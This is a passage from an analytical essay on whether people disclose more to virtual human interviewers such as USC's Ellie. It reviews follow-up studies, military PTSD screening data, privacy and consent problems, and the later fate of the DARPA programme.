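Everyone in the experiment talked with Ellie. Nobody talked face to face with a human interviewer or filled in an ordinary symptom form for comparison. Yet Abrams, writing for USC's news site, reported that patients were more willing to open up "to virtual humans than actual ones". USC Institute for Creative Technologies' *Pacific Standard Features ICT Findings Showing People Disclose More* (2014) goes further and makes the comparison with "an actual human health professional". Hatmaker's *Study shows you’re more honest with a virtual doctor*, in the Daily Dot, makes much the same claim.

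Research papers have also made this mistake. *How does a virtual human earn your trust?* (You, Ghosh and colleagues, 2022) cites the study as evidence that people disclose more to virtual humans than to humans. *The Potential of Chatbots for Emotional Support and Promoting Mental Well-Being* cites it for the claim that people share more with machine-operated agents than with human-operated ones, although the actual operator made no difference in the study. Lucas gave a more careful summary in an interview quoted in USC Institute for Creative Technologies' *Psychology Today Features Study Suggesting People Disclose More to Virtual Humans* (2014), saying that virtual humans can increase disclosure by making people feel that "their responses are not currently being observed".

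The missing comparisons matter because people often treat computers socially, and Gratch and colleagues warn that an animated interviewer might prompt more impression management than a plain questionnaire. They also cite a doctoral study in which people who used a virtual human repeatedly gave increasingly flattering answers over time, while people who used a text-based system gave less flattering ones. A single session with Ellie could not have shown such a change.

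### Later tests of belief

Other researchers have since tested the idea with their own avatars and chatbots. In a New Zealand experiment close to the 2014 design, 111 adults talked about an embarrassing personal event with an avatar. The researchers told some of them that a human operated the avatar and others that a computer did. This made no difference to how much people reported or how good their reports were. However, people reported more, and gave better reports, to a faceless avatar that looked like a moving sound wave than to one with a human face. Because this experiment measured what people said, it seriously challenges the idea that belief alone makes people disclose more.

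Believing that a partner is artificial can even make people less forthcoming. In *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions* (Kleinert, Waldschütz and colleagues, 2026), students exchanged written answers to personal questions with a partner. Either humans or a language model had written the partner's answers in advance, and the researchers separately varied whether students believed the partner was a human or an AI. Among 334 students, those who thought they had an AI partner wrote shorter answers and felt less close to it afterwards (3.72 against 4.17 on a nine-step scale).

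The real source of the answers also had an effect. When all the students thought their partner was human, those who got the AI's answers used slightly more personal and emotional language. The AI's answers contained more such language than the human ones, and people tend to open up when their partner does. Ellie asked questions without revealing much about herself, so this finding may apply more to chatbots that act as companions than to interviewers.

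Alsaad, Alanezi and colleagues (2026), in *Can Medical Chatbots Trigger Disinhibition and Encourage Health Information Disclosure?*, asked 373 people to imagine a mental health consultation that ended with a question about seeing or hearing things that others don't. Average willingness to disclose was 4.78 with a doctor face to face, 4.23 with a doctor by chat and 3.85 with a chatbot. The difference between the two chat conditions, which had identical scripts, was not significant. That comparison was weak because many people in the doctor-by-chat group thought they were dealing with a machine. Their average agreement with that statement was 5.12 on a seven-point scale, against 5.92 in the chatbot group. The clearer result is that people were more willing to disclose to a doctor in person, though they were only imagining the consultation and did not have to reveal anything real.

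### Comparisons with human interviewers

Pickard and Roster (2020), in *Using computer automated systems to conduct personal interviews*, compared a human interviewer with automated ones, which many people mistakenly thought the 2014 study had done. They randomly assigned 158 students to answer sensitive questions from a human, an animated interviewer or a recorded voice with no face. They measured disclosure using the students' own reports and trained judges' scores. Students disclosed significantly more to the voice than to the two interviewers with faces, and disclosure to the animated interviewer and the human did not differ significantly. The experiment changed the interviewer and the medium together, so it cannot isolate the effect of believing that no one is watching. But along with the New Zealand results, it suggests that Ellie's face, which the designers hoped would build rapport,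 may also make people more guarded.

One possible explanation is the threshold model of social influence, which Yokotani and colleagues discuss. According to this model, people respond socially to a character if they believe a human controls it or if it behaves realistically enough. A very lifelike interviewer could then make people feel judged even when they know it is a program.

Yokotani and colleagues' own results mostly favoured the human interviewer. Each of 55 Japanese university students had one interview with a virtual agent and another with a clinical psychologist who had over ten years' experience. The students felt much more rapport with the psychologist and told him more about past depression and social anxiety. Eating disorders were the exception, as students in four cases described more severe symptoms to the agent. One woman told the agent that she binged more than twice a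 week but told the psychologist that she did so once in six months.

The cause of these differences is unclear. The agent was female and the psychologist male, which could explain why students were more open with the agent about menstruation and body weight. The two also used different diagnostic interviews. The psychologist's took longer and covered symptoms over a person's whole life, so he had more chances to hear about past depression. The study had only one psychologist, so the results may also reflect his particular skill.

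Studies with robots suggest the same. *Comparing Self-Disclosure Themes and Semantics to a Human, a Robot* (2025) uses data from three experiments, with 26, 27 and 61 participants, in which each person answered personal questions from a human, a small humanoid robot and a smart speaker. People in experiments of this kind generally disclosed more to the human. *Do We Talk to Robots Like Therapists, and Do They Respond Accordingly?* (2025) reports no significant difference in the topics they talked about. The interviewers in these comparisons differed in body, voice and apparent nature at once.

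Averages may also hide differences between people. *Virtual humans elicit socially anxious interactants’ verbal self-disclosure* cites earlier findings that socially anxious people disclose less than others face to face, but open up more online when there are fewer nonverbal cues. An automated interviewer might therefore help people who fear judgement most, even if it does little for others.

### Interviewers built on language models

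Language models can ask far more flexible follow-up questions than Ellie could. In *Can AI interview?*, Guven, Gårdhus and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 41 university students to a text interview with either a human or a small language model, and told them which it was. The interviews lasted about equally long, but the students wrote roughly 65 percent more text for the AI because it asked more than twice as many questions. Individual answers were, if anything, longer with the human interviewers. The researchers found no difference in how specific the answers were, but with so few students they could have missed a fairly large one.

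This experiment kept the medium constant but changed the interviewer and the students' beliefs together. Its topic, how students ask for help with their studies, was also much less sensitive than trauma or suicidal thoughts. Only students with the AI interviewer used the button for skipping a question. People may find it easier to refuse a machine, in which case a lack of social pressure could reduce disclosure as well as increase it.

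Evidence on more sensitive subjects is more limited. *MimiTalk* (2025) reports that people were franker about academic integrity and unethical uses of AI in AI-led interviews than in human-led ones. In *AI Telephone Surveying* (2025), most respondents said they were at least as comfortable discussing topics such as personal finances, crime and violence with an AI interviewer as with a human. However, people who feel comfortable are not necessarily candid, and "at least as comfortable" includes everyone who had no preference.

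When researchers ask directly, people often say they would prefer to talk to a human. Participants in Hsu's *Eliciting Information from Adults* (2020) preferred disclosing information face to face to a human professional over disclosing it to an avatar. You and colleagues interviewed 17 students in computing courses, most of whom felt uncomfortable about confiding in a virtual human. Nearly all became more willing when the researchers explained that a trained professional would later review what they said to help them. Knowing that a human would see their answers gave these students a reason to talk, provided that they trusted the institution behind the system.

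## Service members' answers and who may see them

Soldiers may find it harder than students to trust the institution behind a virtual interviewer, because the same institution asks about their nightmares and decides their next posting. Lucas and colleagues found that service members reported more symptoms to Ellie than on the PDHA, the post-deployment questionnaire that goes into their health records. It is unclear how much of the difference was due to Ellie, and nobody checked whether the extra symptoms were real. Participants were also promised confidentiality that a military clinic would find hard to maintain.

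### Three symptoms, asked about in different ways

The first study, in 2013, involved 29 members of the Colorado National Guard who had just returned from a year in Afghanistan. Nobody in the unit declined to take part, but technical failures left only 24 people with usable results. The researchers looked at three core symptoms of PTSD: nightmares or unwanted memories, avoiding reminders of a bad experience, and being constantly on guard or easily startled. Each soldier answered questions about these symptoms on the official PDHA, on an anonymous computer copy of it, and in the middle of a longer interview with Ellie. Two coders classed each spoken answer as a yes or a no and agreed every time.

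For the second study, in 2014 and 2015, the team paid 132 service members and veterans $30 each. Many of them had not recently come home from a deployment, so the team did not collect official forms. Participants filled in an anonymous form that used Ellie's exact wording, and the PCL, a longer PTSD questionnaire. The table shows the average number of symptoms participants reported, out of three.

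| Group | People | Official PDHA | Anonymous form | Ellie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study 1 | 24 | 0.25 | 0.33 | 0.79 |
| Study 2, everyone | 126 | – | 1.05 | 1.21 |
| Study 2, lower half on the PCL | 64 | – | 0.17 | 0.53 |
| Study 2, upper half on the PCL | 62 | – | 1.95 | 1.92 |

In the first study, the averages work out to about 6 symptoms on the official forms, 8 on the anonymous forms and 19 in the interviews with Ellie, out of a possible 72. The interview average differed significantly from both of the others (p = .01 and p = .04), but with numbers this small, four or five soldiers could account for the whole difference.

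The second study was five times larger, and the overall difference was much smaller (p = .08). Nearly all of it came from people who scored in the lower half on the PCL, who reported about three times as many symptoms to Ellie as on the form (p < .001). Lucas and colleagues suggest that Ellie could therefore detect people who go unnoticed in ordinary screening.

The second study is mainly about veterans, who no longer have a military career to protect. The published averages imply that only about 16 of the 126 people were on active duty. Across the form and the interview, active-duty members reported an average of 0.16 symptoms, compared with 1.27 for the veterans. Either the active-duty members were much healthier or they were still holding back, even with Ellie.

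### Rapport, or a different kind of question?

Lucas and colleagues argue that rapport explains the results. The anonymous form and the interview both kept answers out of military records, so the researchers think the extra symptoms people reported in the interview must come from something Ellie adds. In the first study, anonymity alone made no significant difference (p = .66), which is surprising given its large effect at Fort Stewart. However, the Fort Stewart researchers compared the 1,712 soldiers who volunteered for the anonymous form with the full group of 3,502, so some of that effect may reflect who volunteered.

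In the first study, Ellie's questions also differed from those on the form. The PDHA question is about an experience "so frightening, horrible, or upsetting" that in the past month the person was "constantly on guard, watchful, or easily startled". Ellie asked about "any times recently when you felt jumpy or easily startled". A soldier who had jumped at a slammed door the week before could truthfully answer yes to Ellie and no on the form.

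The second study removed this difference, but people still ticked a box on the form and talked freely to Ellie. Her questions also suit a conversation better than a form. Someone who reads "Can you tell me about any bad dreams" above a yes-or-no box might tick "no" because they would rather not talk about it. When people talk freely, the coders decide what counts as a symptom. In one answer they classed as avoidance, the participant described leaving situations early and not talking to "those people". On a form, the participant would have had to decide whether this behaviour was related to a traumatic memory. Lucas and colleagues accept that open questions may explain part of the effect, and suggest testing this with a written form with space for open answers.

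Everyone also completed the anonymous form before talking to Ellie, so the form may have reminded people of things they then mentioned in the interview. Lucas and colleagues point out that some of the soldiers in the first study completed the official PDHA last, and the gap between that form and Ellie was still the largest. They concede that this does not rule out an order effect in the comparison with the anonymous form, the comparison their argument about rapport depends on.

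The result for people with low PCL scores may also have a statistical explanation. Participants filled in the PCL and the anonymous form in the same session. Anyone who was quick to tick "no" that day would tend to score in the lower half on the PCL and close to zero on the form, so a second round of questions could only raise their score. By the same reasoning, the upper half's scores should have fallen a little, but they hardly changed. If everyone reported slightly more to Ellie and scores also moved towards the middle, the results would look much like the published ones even if Ellie had no special ability to find hidden cases.

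The interview recorded the person's face and voice on video, while the form was a set of ticked boxes. If people worry about being identified, they should have been more guarded with Ellie, but they disclosed at least as much to her as on the form.

The biggest gap in the evidence is that no clinician interviewed these people, so nobody knows which answers were true. The researchers take more reported symptoms as a sign of more honesty, but an interviewer who invites people to describe bad dreams may also hear about ordinary ones. Cogito, the institute's partner, did include clinical interviews in a trial of its own phone software, reported in *Behavioral Indicators on a Mobile Sensing Platform Predict Clinically Validated Psychiatric Symptoms* (2017). In that trial, 73 people with at least one symptom of depression or PTSD carried study phones for 12 weeks and then had a structured interview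 with a trained clinician. A similar interview after each session with Ellie would have shown whether the sessions were identifying real cases.

### What happened after the research

For DARPA's programme, the research centre CRESST at the University of California, Los Angeles, evaluated SimSensei and Cogito's phone app, VetGuard, for use with veterans. CRESST's public summary describes the two tools but gives no results. DARPA also signed an agreement that let the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) run a pilot study. According to AFCEA, the VA was to assess whether the technology was suitable for patient care, or for training counsellors, who could use it to review how they interact with patients.

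There is no public sign that this pilot took place or that either project led to routine use of Ellie. Fierce Biotech's *VA contracts with DARPA-backed startup for real-time behavioral analytics, mental health app* reports that the VA later contracted with Cogito to study the company's Companion app, with final data due in 2016. A phone app may have been easier to adopt, since it needs no private room or camera equipment, but neither organisation has explained the choice.

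### From a research promise to a medical record

Participants in both studies sat alone in a private room. The researchers replaced names with code numbers and told participants that nobody would observe the interview and that the recordings would not go to anyone outside the research team.

A clinic could not use Ellie on these terms. DeVault and colleagues suggested that clinicians might compare a person's distress indicators with those from the previous week or month, which would require storing the results under the patient's name. In the military, the results would probably go into the same kind of record as the PDHA. US health privacy rules allow military doctors to give commanders the information needed to judge whether someone is fit for duty.

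The first study therefore lacks the comparison that matters most for real use. The soldiers filled out an official form and an anonymous form and talked with Ellie confidentially, but none talked with her knowing that her findings would enter the official record. It is unclear how much of her advantage would remain under that condition.

### The promised trust framework

According to DARPA's summary of the programme, researchers would work with "leading privacy experts" to develop a "trust framework" through which warfighters could control and safely share their data. USC Institute for Creative Technologies' *Detection and Computational Analysis of Psychological Signals (DCAPS)* contains nearly the same wording. DARPA has since marked the programme as complete, but its page still says the programme "will develop" the framework.

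The term was common in discussions of online privacy at the time. Wladawsky-Berger (2011), who had just joined the board of the non-profit ID³, quotes its definition of the term as a "combination of software mechanisms, contracts, and rules" for sharing and protecting information, with a standard of performance that outsiders can verify. Alex Pentland, a professor at the MIT Media Lab, co-founded ID³ and helped create openPDS, which may be the closest thing to the framework that DARPA promised.

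De Montjoye, Shmueli and colleagues (2014), in *openPDS*, describe a personal data store, a secure space where someone's phone records, locations and other data stay under that person's control. Companies and researchers send a small program into the store, where it does its calculation and returns only the answer, so they do not receive a copy of the data. A music app, for example, could receive the title of the next song to play but not the user's location. The user can see what data each program will have access to and can later withdraw permission.

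MIT Media Lab's *Philosophy In line with current policy thinking* presents openPDS as a working model of the US government's online identity strategy, apparently the same strategy DARPA cited. The first field study of openPDS used smartphones to follow people with PTSD or depression, and a comparison group, for a month. De Montjoye and colleagues refer readers to a 2013 Cogito report on a "trust framework" for details of the study. They do not mention DARPA's programme, so the connection is an inference, but this was probably at least part of the promised framework.

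De Montjoye and colleagues report that 81 percent of 21 early users said they would use the system in their own lives. Participants rated the importance of being able to delete their data at 4.1 out of 5. They were generally comfortable sharing data with a doctor or mental health specialist, but seemed less comfortable sharing it with friends and family.

All of this concerned phone data, and nothing published shows that the team stored Ellie's interviews in the same way. A personal data store would also protect soldiers less if it held the interviews. If a soldier's video stayed in the store and a clinic could ask only whether the soldier showed signs of depression, the clinic would never see the video, but it would still learn what the soldier might want to hide. Control over the data would help only if the soldier could refuse the request without anyone holding the refusal against them.

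### Hidden operators and shared recordings

In the 140 Wizard-of-Oz sessions, and with some people in the computer frame of the 2014 experiment, hidden operators listened to participants who thought Ellie was automated. The researchers debriefed participants after the 2014 experiment.

Psychologists have long used this kind of deception when a study would not work without it, and the team needed the operators' choices to build the automated version. But people told Ellie about trauma and depression, and some may have said things they would have kept from a human listener. A debriefing comes too late to prevent this, but letting people withdraw their recordings once they know the truth would be a partial remedy.

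Even with the automated Ellie, people could misunderstand who might learn about them from the conversation. DARPA's programme manager told AFCEA that people open up because "there is no human in the loop". No human takes part in the conversation itself, but the purpose of the programme was to give human professionals information about the people Ellie interviewed.

Outside researchers have also received recordings from the wider project. The USC Institute for Creative Technologies' *Extended DAIC End-User License Agreement* allows them to use the extended corpus only for non-commercial research, and they may not pass it on. They may use examples in papers and talks if they protect participants' identities.

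These terms do not require secure storage, set a date for deleting the files or forbid researchers from trying to identify participants. They also include no procedure for removing a recording if a participant later asks. Removing names may not be enough to hide a participant's identity, because someone who knows them could recognise their voice or life story. The National Guard soldiers were promised that their recordings would stay with the team, and the agreement does not specify whose interviews are in the release, so there is no reason to assume that theirs are included.

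### Signs that people do not choose to give

People can choose what they tell Ellie, but they have much less control over their faces and voices. The team also interviewed a group of service members before and after a deployment to Afghanistan. Rizzo and colleagues reported that the group showed more sad expressions and fewer happy ones after returning. Someone who answered "I'm fine" to every question could still have contributed to that result, because it was based on expressions.

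Without analysing any words, software in Cogito's phone trial used calls, texts, locations and the sound of weekly audio diaries to predict the symptoms that clinicians had identified. The researchers measured accuracy as the probability that a randomly chosen person with a symptom would get a higher score than a randomly chosen person without it, so guessing gives 0.50. The results were 0.83 for social connectedness, 0.75 for interest in activities, 0.74 for depressed mood and 0.56 for fatigue. Accuracy would probably be lower in ordinary use, because the researchers had left out people with borderline symptoms.

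A person who agrees to answer questions about sleep may not expect software to measure the tension in their voice, so consent to the interview does not cover this kind of analysis. A clinic would need to explain the analysis beforehand, though the person still could not know what the software would find.

Lawmakers have started to restrict such systems. Since February 2025, the European Union's AI Act has banned AI that infers people's emotions from biometric data, such as their faces or voices, in workplaces and schools. The ban has an exception for medical and safety reasons, which might cover Ellie in a clinic, and the Act does not apply to systems used only for military purposes. Illinois passed a stricter law in August 2025 that bars licensed therapists from letting AI communicate therapeutically with clients or detect their emotions or mental states. SimSensei was designed to do something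 very close to both, although a state law like this may not bind a military or VA hospital.

### Does candour depend on an illusion?

If people disclose more when they feel unobserved, whoever runs the system has a reason to encourage that feeling. A developer who judged Ellie by the number of symptoms people reported would want a private room, a sympathetic face and a privacy notice that nobody reads closely. A false sense of privacy would help the developer as much as a justified one, at least until people found out.

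Commercial chatbots raise the same concern. KFF Health News' *Your New Therapist* describes an Arizona man who values chatbots, even "shady" ones, because he can share more secrets with them than with his therapist. New America's *How AI-Powered Mental Health Apps Are Handling Personal Information* reports that users of one app, Mindspa, must deactivate their accounts to delete details such as their name or age. The people who tested openPDS considered deletion important, but a user absorbed in a conversation may not think to check whether an app allows it.

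The best reply to this argument is that the sense of privacy can be justified. Ellie's operators could truthfully tell people that nobody is watching live, that one named clinician will see a summary, and that their commander will not see it. The sealed-envelope surveys and the student interviews by You and colleagues give some reason to think people would still talk.

Veterans' attitudes are less clear. According to a Cogito report cited by AFCEA, veterans favoured sharing their data with health professionals. *Behavioral Indicators on a Mobile Sensing Platform Predict Clinically Validated Psychiatric Symptoms* gives average comfort ratings from what appears to be the same trial: 3.25 out of 5 for sharing with mental health providers and 3.08 for sharing with physicians, both barely above the middle of the scale. Only a third of the participants were veterans, and the trial excluded anyone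 on active duty. It also had a Certificate of Confidentiality from the National Institutes of Health, which gives research data a legal protection that patients' data do not get in ordinary care.

Telling people truthfully who will see their answers before they consent would end the deception, but it might also make them less candid. This is most likely in the military, where many people fear the record more than the person who reads it. A soldier who learns that Ellie's findings will go on file may answer its questions just as they would answer the PDHA. Researchers could test this by randomly assigning service members to be told that their answers will go to a research team, to a clinician or into their military record, and then having an independent clinician assess everyone. Neither the 2014 experiment nor the two studies of service members included such a comparison.
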